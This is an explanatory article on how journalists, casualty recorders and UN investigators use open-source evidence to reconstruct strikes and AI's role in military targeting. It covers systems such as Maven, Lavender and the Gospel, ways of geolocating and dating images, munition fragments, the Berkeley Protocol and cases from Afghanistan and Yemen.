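# Reconstructing how AI systems were used in conflict from open-source evidence

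## What does it mean to say that AI was used in a strike?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for vehicles, score people by how suspicious they appear, suggest buildings to bomb and steer some weapons in the last seconds of flight. They rarely say which strikes involved AI. Most public knowledge about this comes from journalists, casualty recorders, human rights researchers and United Nations investigators. They work from open-source evidence, meaning information that a person can lawfully obtain without official access, such as video, satellite images, wreckage, contracts, published leaks and interviews. They have used this evidence to try to reconstruct AI's role in Gaza, Ukraine, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Libya.

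People usually say only that "AI was used" in a strike, which could mean that a program picked the target or that it translated one text message weeks earlier.

### How a target becomes a strike

Targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible. Deliberate targeting handles targets that staff can fit into a daily plan, which they usually start preparing three or four days ahead, while dynamic targeting handles those that turn up too late for the plan. Dynamic targeting has six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff may have to complete them in minutes. Both kinds follow a loop called the targeting cycle, in which staff collect data, find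 a possible target, decide whether it qualifies, approve the attack, carry it out and study the result to inform the next round.

In an invented case, a militia is firing rockets from somewhere near a town, and an air force wants to stop it. A truck repair garage stands at the edge of the town.

Computer vision software, which recognises objects in pictures, scans each new satellite image of the district. It flags the garage because trucks have begun to arrive there at night. Such software has learned what a truck looks like from labelled images. It typically returns a box around part of the image, a label and a confidence score, none of which shows what the trucks are for.

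A different program scores people. It compares the phone records, contacts and movements of everyone in the district with those of known militiamen, and gives the garage's owner a high score. He rings militiamen because he mends their trucks, so his score could be a false positive. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the casualty-recording group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, illustrates how such a score might work in a fictional strike. In the story, the system scores people from 1 to 10 and counts anyone at 7 or above as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence.

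Next, a program that suggests structures to attack combines the night traffic, the intercepted calls and the owner's score, and adds the garage to its list. Staff see the list on a data-fusion platform, which gathers the separate feeds onto one map and may also suggest which unit could attack and with what weapon. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, translates an intercepted message, summarizes the file in a paragraph and ranks the garage against forty other candidates. An officer reads the paragraph and approves the strike.

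The weapon is a small explosive drone. Jamming cuts its link to the pilot just before impact, and its guidance software keeps it aimed at the truck the pilot chose. Manufacturers call this "last mile" autonomy. Ukrainian firms sell it as an answer to Russian jamming (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). The strike kills the garage owner and his nephew. Afterwards, image software compares pictures of the garage from before and after the strike, and the staff remove it from the list.

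Apart from the guidance software, none of these systems is directly involved in the explosion. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise places most current use of decision-support systems (software that processes data and offers people information or recommendations) before the use of force, in planning, targeting and assessing attacks. The crater is therefore the wrong place to look for evidence of most kinds of AI. Errors can also pass from one system to another. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes several types of algorithm "chained together", each with its own flaws and each feeding the others. For example, if a translation is wrong, the summary based on it is wrong too, and the officer sees only the summary.

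### The systems with names

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, is one of four systems that come up repeatedly. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven's original purpose was to sort drone footage and find possible militant hideouts. Its algorithms now also detect and track objects in satellite imagery and radar data. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir stepped in.

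Palantir's Maven Smart System combines Project Maven's detections with radar, intercepted communications and other data, and it can propose a unit, a weapon and a line of attack. In late 2024 it gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which commanders could use to list targets by type and rank them.

Writers often use "Maven" for both the detection algorithms and the platform that displays their results. Klare treats the platform as the old programme under a new name, while *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, distinguishes the platform from the algorithms. Shabibi's usage is safer because staff could use the platform to plan a strike on a building that a human analyst had found, with no machine detection in the file.

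Lavender, an Israeli system, is essentially a database of people. According to Wood and colleagues, it uses phone and messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address to calculate a risk score and rank people for possible attack. The Gospel, also Israeli, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. Israel maintains that such systems only assist human analysts.

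### Why the phrase is ambiguous

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop talking about "military AI" as if it were one thing. They sort the systems by what they do. Some process intelligence, recommend targets or guide weapons. Others predict when an aircraft will need repair, automate mid-air refuelling, play war games, search policy documents or draft emails. The U.S. Air Force, for example, has a predictive maintenance system named PANDA. Taken literally, the statement that AI was used in the garage strike would be true even if the only AI involved had scheduled an engine overhaul for the surveillance aircraft.

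The AI systems close to a strike decision fail in different ways, so a criticism of one may not apply to another. Facial recognition can confuse two people. Software that monitors radio traffic can mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. A system that recommends targets can be accurate on average and still do damage, because the way it presents a suggestion inclines the officer to accept it. Saying that "the AI" got a target wrong leaves open which of these happened, and each would leave different traces. *Kill Chain* recounts that after an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, much of the coverage focused on whether Claude had selected the school. That question singles out one component of a long process before anyone has established that any component was at fault.

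The usual reassurance, that a human was "in the loop", is no more exact. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that such labels do not describe how systems behave. A loitering munition, a drone that circles before it dives on a target, may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which software executes it. A system that only advises commanders can still shape a decision to kill. The phrase also covers both an officer who spends an hour on the garage file and one who spends ten seconds on it.

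### Seven levels of claim

It helps to sort statements about AI by how much they assert, and seven levels are enough for most purposes. Suppose the program suspected in the garage case is the one that proposes buildings.

| Level of claim | What it asserts about the garage strike | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists | Somebody has built a program that proposes buildings as targets | A brochure, a patent or a demonstration at an arms fair |
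| 2. A military acquired it | This air force has the program | A contract with proof of delivery or, for software built in-house, an internal document |
| 3. The military deployed it | Staff in this theatre have it running | An official statement, training material or an operator's account that places it at a particular headquarters |
| 4. Staff used it in the campaign | They drew targets from it during the war against the militia | Statements or testimony covering those months, or internal counts of its proposals |
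| 5. Staff used it in this strike | Its output formed part of the file on the garage | The file, a log entry with the garage's coordinates, or a witness who handled that file |
| 6. It affected the outcome | Without it the garage would be standing, or the strike would have come at another hour or with another weapon | All of the above, and evidence of what staff already knew and would otherwise have done |
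| 7. The model behaved in a given way | It took a repair business for a rocket store because of the night traffic | The model's inputs and outputs and the version in use, ideally with a chance to run it again |

Proof of a higher-numbered level usually proves the lower-numbered ones too. If the program's output is in the garage file, then the program exists and somebody ran it. Proving a lower level does not establish the ones above it, and at every level there are real cases where the evidence goes no further.

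Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues found no statement of exactly how the services were used and could only suggest likely uses. They also report that the U.S. Army has received two of Palantir's Titan trucks, which carry AI targeting software, and that little is known about exactly what the software does. This is good evidence that the Army acquired the software, but it is not evidence that the software was used in a strike.

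Researchers may also learn only later when a system was deployed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026) dated Project Maven's first major deployment to the period after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. By November, Shabibi was drawing on a new book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which placed Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. American strikes in those countries between then and the 2022 invasion, which had seemed too early to involve Maven, became possible but unconfirmed cases of its use.

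Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites Reuters for the claim that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in the war on Iran. This does not establish that Maven supported any particular strike. If the true share were 95 per cent, a strike chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of being among those supported. But investigators choose strikes that killed civilians, and staff may have found the targets of those strikes differently. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that the platform proposed the target or only that it displayed the map.

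One case seems to reach level 6. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim. Shabibi takes Maven's role from Manson's book, so the public learned of it almost seven years after the event. If the account is right, the software affected the outcome, because the vehicle would probably not have been attacked without the detection. But we still learn little about how the model behaved, because it detected a vehicle, as it was built to do, and the judgement that the people inside were hostile may have come from elsewhere.

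### Who investigates, and why the answers are missing

Different investigators have access to different evidence. Reporters have sources inside armies and companies. Casualty recorders such as Airwars document harm strike by strike, naming victims where they can. Human rights organisations examine weapon remnants. Amnesty International, for instance, identified Chinese-made guided munitions in Sudan from bomb fragments. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare*, by the journalist Iain Overton, advises reporters to trace both the chain of command (the officers, lawyers and ministers who authorised an attack) and the chain of systems (the cloud providers, software vendors, subcontractors and investors who made it technically possible).

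Overton's guide also notes that evidence is easier to find the closer one gets to hardware. A missile fragment can carry a serial number that may lead to an export licence, but software that ranked a target on a distant server leaves nothing at the site. Investigators can sometimes use documents instead. The reporting network OCCRP matched import records to the type of hardware on which the spyware Pegasus runs, which gave strong evidence that an Indian spy agency had bought the capability. Showing that someone used it against a particular person takes other evidence, as does showing that targeting software was used in a particular strike.

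A government can admit to every death in a strike without disclosing whether AI was used. The U.S. Defense Department sometimes accepts responsibility for civilian deaths in detail. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress that did so for two attacks in Yemen in 2025, part of a campaign that Airwars had already documented strike by strike. But the military's assessments focus on whether civilians died. Airwars has read hundreds of them, including those in a release of more than 1,000 to *The New York Times* in 2022, and reports that they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

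Secrecy explains much of the gap in public information. According to Shabibi, the number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. Wood and colleagues concede that parts of their survey are educated guesses.

Legal exposure is probably another reason, though this is an inference, since nobody says so publicly. The law of war obliges attackers to take feasible precautions and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A military that admits a program shaped those judgements invites questions about how thoroughly it had tested the program, and a vendor that admits knowing how a customer used its product invites questions too. Lauren Gould of Utrecht University, whom Overton quotes, describes the result: companies say they have no control over how militaries use their technology, and governments often deny using it at all.

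The last possibility is that the military does not know whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command said that computer vision had helped to identify targets. Airwars and *The Independent* later asked about one strike from that night, which killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. If the second answer is true, even a leak or a court order may not settle the question, because nobody recorded the information.

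A military can mark the point at which software enters the process that leads to a strike. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Project Maven, said that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. That disclosure may have come too late for the 2024 strikes, and it would help an investigator only if it stayed attached when a product passed into a strike file.

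## How do investigators establish what was struck, when and by whom?

Investigators without access to the strike file start with a video or photograph posted after an explosion. Before asking about software, they need to establish whether the image comes from the strike in question, and then where and when the bomb fell, what kind of bomb it was and whose aircraft dropped it.

### Saving the post and finding its first copy

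Investigators first save the post, because it may disappear within days. Platforms remove violent material, and people delete posts they regret. Investigators keep the file itself, the web address, the account name, the surrounding text and the time of capture. Many also compute a hash, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters the file, so they can show later that they have not edited it.

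Militaries also remove material. Azmat Khan, who led a *New York Times* investigation of American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, used a program that alerted her when the U.S.-led coalition posted or removed strike videos. She told GIJN in *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths* that she compared the videos with the coalition's answers about particular places and found that the coalition had not logged all of its own coordinates.

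The next step is to look for the earliest copy of the image, usually with a reverse image search, which searches by picture instead of by words. In 2020 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, and Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public material, had more than 150 volunteers working on about 20 Afghan air strikes from the previous year. One strike had hit a home in Baghlan province on 9 July 2019. The Bureau's *Finding the faces of Afghanistan's slaughtered civilians* describes how the team ran a photograph of the victims through English-language, Russian and Chinese search engines. They found more pictures of children's bodies, none of which had been shared before the date of the strike.

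A search like this is much better at showing that a picture is recycled than at confirming that it is genuine. One older copy would have ruled out the Baghlan photograph, but finding none only made it more likely to be genuine, since an older copy could be in a private chat group that no search engine covers. Recycled footage is common enough to make the search worthwhile. Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, mentions several old drone videos that circulated as new within one month of the war in Ukraine.

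### Finding the place

Geolocation means finding where someone took an image. Phones sometimes save their coordinates in the image file, but most social media platforms remove them. The investigator then has to match what the image shows to a map.

In the Baghlan case, a Taliban video named the village, and a humanitarian report helped narrow down its location. The volunteers then listed every feature in the photographs that should be visible from above: a compound with an L-shaped building in its north-eastern corner, a small grove inside it, and a line of trees and low vegetation alongside. They searched satellite maps of the area until one of them found a strong match. The match is convincing because, although many compounds have an L-shaped building, far fewer have one in that corner with those trees around it.

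Reviewers can fail to identify the site of a strike because of how its name is spelled or read. Khan's team found that American military reviewers had abandoned an inquiry into a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the neighbourhood, which Google Maps listed as "Sihah". In another case, the reviewers dismissed claims of deaths at "Al-Bab Al-Gharbi" after looking for two separate places, "Al-Bab" and "Al-Gharbi".

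AI models can do some of this work. In a Georgia Tech test of several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, the best model located 90 per cent of a set of images correctly, compared with 96 per cent for a human team. But the models gave vague reasons for their answers or none. An investigator can use such an answer as a lead, but a reader who doubts the location needs visible details such as trees and walls, which anyone can check against a satellite map.

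### Finding the time

Chronolocation means working out when someone took an image. The upload time sets the latest possible moment, and occasionally a clock or wristwatch is visible. Otherwise, shadows can help, and Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) explains how to use their length.

If a photograph shows a 10-metre pole casting a 14-metre shadow on level ground, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is the pole's height divided by the shadow's length. That is 10/14, or 0.714, which puts the sun about 35.5 degrees above the horizon. Only the ratio matters, so the investigator can measure both lengths on a screen without knowing the pole's real height.

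At a known place and date the sun stands at 35.5 degrees at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. Take Wardak province in Afghanistan, at about 34 degrees north, on 23 September. This is the equinox, when the sun is almost directly above the equator, and a short formula connects the sun's angle *a*, the latitude *φ* and the hour angle *H*, which measures how far the sun is from its highest point of the day:

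sin *a* = cos *φ* × cos *H*

The sine of 35.5 degrees is 0.581 and the cosine of 34 degrees is 0.829, so cos *H* is 0.701 and *H* is about 45.5 degrees. The sun moves 15 degrees an hour, so the photograph was taken about three hours before or after solar noon. Shadows point west in the morning and east in the afternoon, so investigators can tell which from the direction of the shadow.

If the investigator measures the shadow one metre too short or too long, the estimated time shifts by 10 or 11 minutes. A 13-metre shadow would put the sun at 37.6 degrees and a 15-metre shadow at 33.7, each an error of about two degrees. The same mistake causes a much larger error in the time around midday, when the sun's height hardly changes. At solar noon in Wardak on that date, the shadow would be 6.7 metres long, and measuring it as 7.7 metres would make the estimate wrong by about 70 minutes.

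Investigators can use a website called SunCalc to work out the time from shadows. A Bellingcat writer tested the method on his own photograph from Jerusalem and got 09:37, while the camera's clock had recorded 09:43. For a video of people watching an air strike in Yemen he got 16:14, and he recommends giving a window of time instead of a single minute. The method requires flat ground, an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera, and a lens that doesn't distort the picture much.

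Investigators also need a source other than shadows for the date. When the Belgian research group Cylab, in *Shadow analysis #2*, tried to date a photograph from a shadow, its estimate put the sun about seven degrees too high, which shifted the result from March to July or August.

### Comparing satellite images

Investigators can use satellite images to estimate when a strike happened. If a house has a roof in one image and is rubble in the next, it fell some time between the two, and images taken closer together give a narrower range of dates. Khan compared images for each set of coordinates before she travelled, to see whether the damage fitted the military's description of the strike.

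The satellite images come mostly from private companies, which can stop selling them. In the week the Afghan project began, the main provider of affordable images announced that it was withdrawing its service, so the volunteers were never able to confirm their Baghlan coordinates by satellite. In March 2026, during the war on Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs began delaying its images of Iran by 14 days, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reported that by 6 April the company was withholding all its images of the Middle East indefinitely at the U.S. government's request. The company lifted the restrictions by early July, after nearly four months, a change that SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) described as quiet.

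Before the restrictions, the press could report on an attack sooner than the Pentagon. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts that on 2 March CNN published images of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. Investigators can go back to an archive once it reopens, but by then a government has had months in which nobody could check its account against the archived images.

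### What a fragment can and cannot identify

A bomb's casing breaks apart when it explodes, but its guidance kit, the movable fins and electronics that turn an unguided bomb into a guided one, is more likely to survive because it sits some distance from the explosive. Ball and Jenzen-Jones explain in *Guidance kits for Mark 80 series air-delivered bombs* that each kit fits only certain bombs, so investigators can use a surviving fin to work out the bomb's weight.

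Some fragments also carry markings. A CAGE code is a short identifier for a company that supplies governments, and a part number can narrow the identification further. For example, the Open Source Munitions Portal's *What Are Bomb Guidance Kits?* describes a fin marked 76301, the code for Boeing, with a part number that matches kits for 2,000-pound bombs.

Few reporters know a munitions expert, and manufacturers' pictures show weapons intact. So in November 2023 Airwars and the consultancy Armament Research Services launched the Open Source Munitions Portal, a searchable library of images of weapons on the ground, many of them after use. By August 2026 it held 1,809 entries. Staff trace each image to its original source, or as close as they can get. At least two trained reviewers then examine it and discard anything that looks staged. They distinguish classifying a munition by type, such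 as a mortar projectile, from identifying its model. The portal describes all its identifications as tentative because armed forces keep adapting their weapons.

Even experienced people misidentify fragments without such help. Joe Dyke, one of the portal's creators, reported on the Middle East for years. He told GIJN, in *New Open Source Tools and Tips to Investigate Bombing of Civilians*, that he would have mistaken the nosecone of an Israeli air defence missile, found in Israel, for part of an incoming rocket.

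A fragment is also better evidence of who made a weapon than of who used it, because many countries make bombs and kits to the same pattern and allies buy from each other. The lot number on one bomb in the portal shows that General Dynamics produced it in the United States in 2017, but the reviewers know who dropped it only because the Israeli Air Force announced the strike. A fragment doesn't prove where it fell either. In the Baghlan case, a video appeared to show pieces of an American bomb in the wreckage, but somebody had added the shot of the fragments to a longer Taliban film that originally showed none, and the shot was too tight to show the surroundings.

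A satellite-guided bomb steers towards coordinates. A surviving fin is good evidence that the bomb was built to do so, but it doesn't show who proposed those coordinates, or whether an AI system did. Drones are a partial exception, since their electronics may show what the weapon could do on its own.

### Asking survivors and naming the force

Satellite images cannot show who was asleep in a house, so investigators need survivors' accounts, and they often find survivors through online material. In the Baghlan case, a man wrote on Twitter that the victims were his relatives. The team sent him a direct message and within days reached Ismael Khan, who had woken under the rubble with one hand trapped and had lost his wife and six of his children. In another case, a eulogy on Facebook led to the brother of a charity worker killed in a strike on his office.

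Azmat Khan took care not to tell witnesses what the military's documents contained, because people tend to confirm what an interviewer seems to believe. She also warns that online databases miss deaths. In one Afghan village where she spent almost a month, nobody had a death certificate, and she had to go door to door.

Attribution, or deciding whose weapon it was, is usually the hardest step. Sometimes more than one party could plausibly be responsible. After a blast near the Old City of Sanaa in April 2025, the Houthis, the armed group that controls the Yemeni capital, blamed an American air strike, while U.S. Central Command blamed a Houthi air defence missile (The Media Line's *Pentagon Denies Airstrike Killed Civilians at Yemen UNESCO Site*). When bombs hit a migrant detention centre in Saada, also in Yemen, later that month, experts identified fragments of the American-made GBU-39.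 But Israel had used that bomb in Yemen too, so they could not tell from the fragments alone who had dropped it.

In August 2026, more than a year after the Saada strike, the Pentagon accepted that the attack had killed 68 civilians, the number local media had reported, as DeCamp recounts in *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (2026). Its review covered three strikes and found it "more likely than not" that each had harmed civilians. The review relied partly on open-source reporting, according to the Associated Press in *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026).

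### The bomb that killed Masih Mubarez's family

The Bureau and the *New York Times*' Visual Investigations team combined these techniques to investigate the case that led to the volunteer project. The investigation took more than eight months. Bellingcat joined the Bureau's work only afterwards.

Masih Ur-Rahman Mubarez was working in Iran when his wife, Amina, rang him from their village in Wardak at 4 a.m. on 23 September 2018. She said that soldiers were raiding the village and that some of them spoke English. Later that morning, a bomb destroyed their house and killed Amina, the couple's seven children and four young cousins. Only the American and Afghan air forces were bombing Afghanistan at the time, and neither accepted responsibility.

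The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *One bomb. 11 children killed* (2019) sets out what each piece of evidence added. The village was in Taliban territory and too dangerous for reporters to visit, but metadata from photographs Masih had taken gave the coordinates of the house. Satellite images of those coordinates showed damage consistent with an air strike. They also showed a burial site, which the team matched to photographs of the children's graves. Neither the damage nor the graves appeared in any satellite image taken before 23 September.

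That established the place, and the date matched the family's account. To identify the attacker, the reporters used photographs of metal fragments, reportedly from the rubble. Most of the fragments were unremarkable, but one carried the CAGE code of Woodward, an American company that makes components for the JDAM, a satellite guidance kit. Weapons experts then recognised a pattern of four bolts on a tail fin as part of a JDAM. The reporters searched defence news archives and asked the experts who could have used one. The Afghan air force could not have, which left the United States as the only candidate.

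Two steps in this reasoning were weaker than the rest. The reporters had not collected the fragments themselves, and the last step depended on no other air force in the country being able to drop a JDAM. The American military's statements then removed most of the doubt. In October 2018 a spokesperson had said there were "no connections" between American actions and the reported deaths. In February the military said it had no record of any strike in the district on the day of the bombing. As the Bureau prepared to publish, the military admitted bombing the house, and days later it added that soldiers had reported taking fire from there. The Bureau later said the exact coordinates had prompted the reversal.

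The reason for the strike is still disputed. The military maintained that only combatants had died. *Caught between US and Taliban, a family dies*, in the *New York Times*, quotes two villagers who said there was no gunfire that morning, but notes that people living under the Taliban could face retribution for saying otherwise. The house stood about 200 metres from a Taliban prison that the soldiers had raided, so the bomb may have hit it by accident. After eight months of work and an American admission, the investigators knew who had dropped the bomb but not why that house had become a target. Any targeting software would have been used in selecting the target.

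### The quarry near Sanaa

In early April 2025 an anonymous account on X, @VleckieHond, which analyses satellite images of Yemen, marked a quarry on the outskirts of Sanaa as an underground Houthi base. The user had relied partly on another user's claim that there was a missile launcher at the site. Later that month American aircraft struck the location. Airwars (2025), drawing on 42 sources, puts the strike at about 8 p.m. on 27 April and counts at least 11 civilians killed, eight of them children, in four homes in the Thaqban area. Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* gives the date as 28 April and the death toll as eight.

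The user then apologised for "a very severe mistake", explaining that the site had been marked only as a "possible" base in private notes. The user also doubted that Central Command took its targeting data from Twitter.

Two facts give reason to suspect a link. A publication of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the U.S. military academy, had cited the account's work, so some people close to the military knew of it. Drop Site also points out that the Pentagon has paid Palantir and other companies for data analysis programs that use material scraped from social media. If one of these programs picked up the post, an amateur's guess could have reached a target list without the word "possible" that qualified it.

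Nobody has shown that this happened. Gizmodo's *I Really Hope the U.S. Isn't Using X* notes that there is no direct evidence that the government used the post, and the Pentagon did not answer Drop Site's question about it. The post came before the strike, but this proves little, because military analysts looking at similar satellite images could have made the same mistake independently. They might also have had other intelligence, good or bad, about the same place. It is also unclear whether the four homes were the intended target. The strike was not among the three that the Pentagon accepted in August 2026, though it may be one of 15 others still under assessment.

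The physical record of the Thaqban strike is about as good as such records get. Airwars has exact coordinates for all four homes, the approximate hour, and names for nine of the eleven dead. This evidence would look the same whether an analyst had picked out the quarry by eye, an officer had read the post, or a program had scraped the post and put the location on a list. It does not reach the first level of the seven-level scale for any targeting software, because nothing at the site shows that such software exists.

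## How is the evidence checked, and how sure must investigators be?

A reporter, a casualty recorder, a UN commission and a prosecutor may all start from the same video of a strike. They need different degrees of certainty before stating a finding, but each must show that the video is what it appears to be and that nobody has altered it.

### The Berkeley Protocol

For years investigators checked open-source evidence in their own ways. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to give them common rules in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written after more than 150 consultations. OHCHR issued the final version in 2022. The drafters had legal proceedings in mind, so the rules may be stricter than those that journalists usually follow.

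The Protocol defines open-source information narrowly, as whatever any member of the public can observe, buy or request. This does not include conversations with witnesses, even if the investigator found them online. Leaked files that somebody has posted count as open source, though using them may raise legal or ethical problems. Much of what outsiders know about targeting software comes from interviews, so the Protocol covers only part of the relevant evidence.

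Its 14 principles cover professional conduct, method and ethics. Many apply to professional work generally, such as competence and respect for the law. Objectivity matters most for AI because it requires investigators to develop several working hypotheses and favour none of them. In the invented case of the repair garage, they would write down at the start that a program may have proposed the building, an analyst may have spotted it, or an informant may have named it. Then they would look for evidence that distinguishes between these explanations. An investigator who starts with only the first will find plenty of material that fits it, but most of that material will fit the other two equally well.

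The principle of data minimisation, collecting only what is relevant, is in some tension with the principle of preservation, saving material before it vanishes. Investigators limit what they collect partly because prosecutors may have to review everything collected and disclose it to the defence. But material left uncollected can be lost. According to GIJN, the BBC reported in 2023 that platforms' AI moderation had removed videos of human rights violations in Ukraine without archiving them. When removal is likely, OHCHR advises investigators to immediately save the most reliable version they know of and keep checking afterwards.

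An investigation under the Protocol goes through six stages, often several times: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Suppose a neighbour has posted a video of the garage burning. The investigator records the research question, the search terms and the search engines that led to the post, then quickly assesses whether the video is relevant, whether it looks reliable, whether it is safe to download and whether the platform will delete it.

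Online evidence collected for court needs at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. It is good practice to also save the video file, any metadata, the surrounding comments, the collector's name and internet address, and a hash, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The investigator then stores the original securely and works on a copy. A log called the chain of custody lists everyone who has held the file, when they held it and what they did with it. Information technology experts recommend keeping at least three copies, on at least two kinds of storage, with one in a different place. Staff can occasionally recompute the hashes of randomly chosen files to check whether the data has decayed.

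Investigators check the person who posted a video, the file itself and the scene it shows. The final report should describe the methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and include any gaps and any evidence that contradicts its conclusions.

A matching hash and an unbroken chain of custody establish that the file in court is the one the investigator downloaded, but they establish nothing about what happened before the download. If the neighbour had posted footage of a different fire, the hash would still match and the chain of custody would still be unbroken.

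OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol mentions AI mainly as a tool that investigators may use on their own data, and warns about bias. It has no procedure for establishing that a military used AI. Its rules for capturing web pages are also hard to apply to a targeting recommendation, because preserving one would mean keeping the input data, the software version, the output and a record of what the operator saw. Nearly all of that is stored on military servers.

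The Protocol draws a helpful legal distinction between crime-based evidence, which concerns what happened, where and to whom, and linkage evidence, which connects the event to the people responsible. Photographs and satellite images from a strike are mostly crime-based. Evidence about targeting software is usually closer to linkage evidence, since it concerns how officers reached a decision and what they knew at the time.

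### From newsroom to courtroom

Newsrooms have no fixed standard of proof. Many editors want at least two sources, but GIJN describes more demanding checks in the investigations it recommends. Reporters checked testimony against procurement records, those records against trade data, and the trade data against signs that somebody had used the equipment. This works because an error in a witness's memory is unlikely to match an error in a customs form.

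Airwars researchers find a claim of harm with a date and a place, then collect every source that refers to it. Other staff assess the material, which goes through at least three rounds of review, according to Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026). Airwars uses grades, which its *Methodology* defines and calls provisional.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A military has accepted responsibility for killing or injuring the civilians |
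| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a military probably or certainly acted nearby on that date |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm, though sometimes in detail |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or no civilians came to harm |

The top grade, "confirmed", therefore depends on an admission rather than the quality of the outside evidence. The American military admitted bombing Masih Mubarez's house but maintained that only combatants had died. On a plain reading, the case would not count as "confirmed", despite eight months of careful work.

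Assigning the lower grades also takes some care. In Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive, a suspected strike outside the Somali village of Bariire in May 2018, which reportedly killed three boys, is graded "weak". Only one journalist reported it, although she had met a herder whose hips the blast had broken. A strike at Gobanle that August is graded "fair". Amnesty International reported three civilian deaths there, while the American command said it had killed four "terrorists". A declassified assessment later indicated that the military had not known who was in the vehicle. A strike at Saakow in September, which reportedly killed three children, is graded "contested" because American, Kenyan and Ethiopian forces were all suspected.

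All three strikes came after Project Maven's algorithms had reportedly reached Somalia. The entries give the type of strike, the cause of death and the suspected attacker, but have no field for the technology that found the target. Airwars was still using its grades in the 2026 war on Iran, and its *How open source techniques can track, record and verify civilians killed* (2026) extends them to attacks on ships.

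Airwars grades locations separately and calls one exact only if images prove it. If a bomb reportedly hit a particular mosque, Airwars records the location only as a nearby landmark until a picture shows the damage, even if the mosque is easy to find on a map. A similar rule would be useful for software. A report that Lavender was the source of a target would count as a lead until somebody produced a record or a witness connecting Lavender to that target.

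UN commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions most commonly ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. This means enough reliable and consistent information to persuade a sensible person, even if other explanations remain possible. The International Criminal Court (ICC) needs proof "beyond reasonable doubt" to convict, although its judges apply lower standards earlier in a case, such as when issuing an arrest warrant. Aksenova and Bergsmo connect the difference to the purpose of each process, since a criminal trial decides whether one person is guilty, while fact-finding missions have wider mandates. Prosecutors must also prove every element of the crime, including what the accused intended or knew.

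None of these standards has an official percentage, but the Pentagon's phrase for the Yemen strikes that it accepted in August 2026, "more likely than not", means anything above 50 per cent.

Evidence gathered under a lower standard of proof can also be used where a higher one applies. A UN mission on Myanmar used open-source information alongside first-hand accounts. It passed its files to a separate body that prepares criminal cases, and the Gambia relied on its reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice. OHCHR gives this as an example of how evidence gathered for one purpose can serve another. Reuse does not make the evidence stronger, and a lawyer who cites both such a report and the posts it relied on is citing some of the same evidence twice.

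### When two sources are really one

The number of sources behind a claim can be badly misleading. Airwars drew on 42 sources for the strike near Sanaa that hit four homes in Thaqban. Those sources might trace back to forty people who saw the aftermath, or to four people whose posts the other sources repeated.

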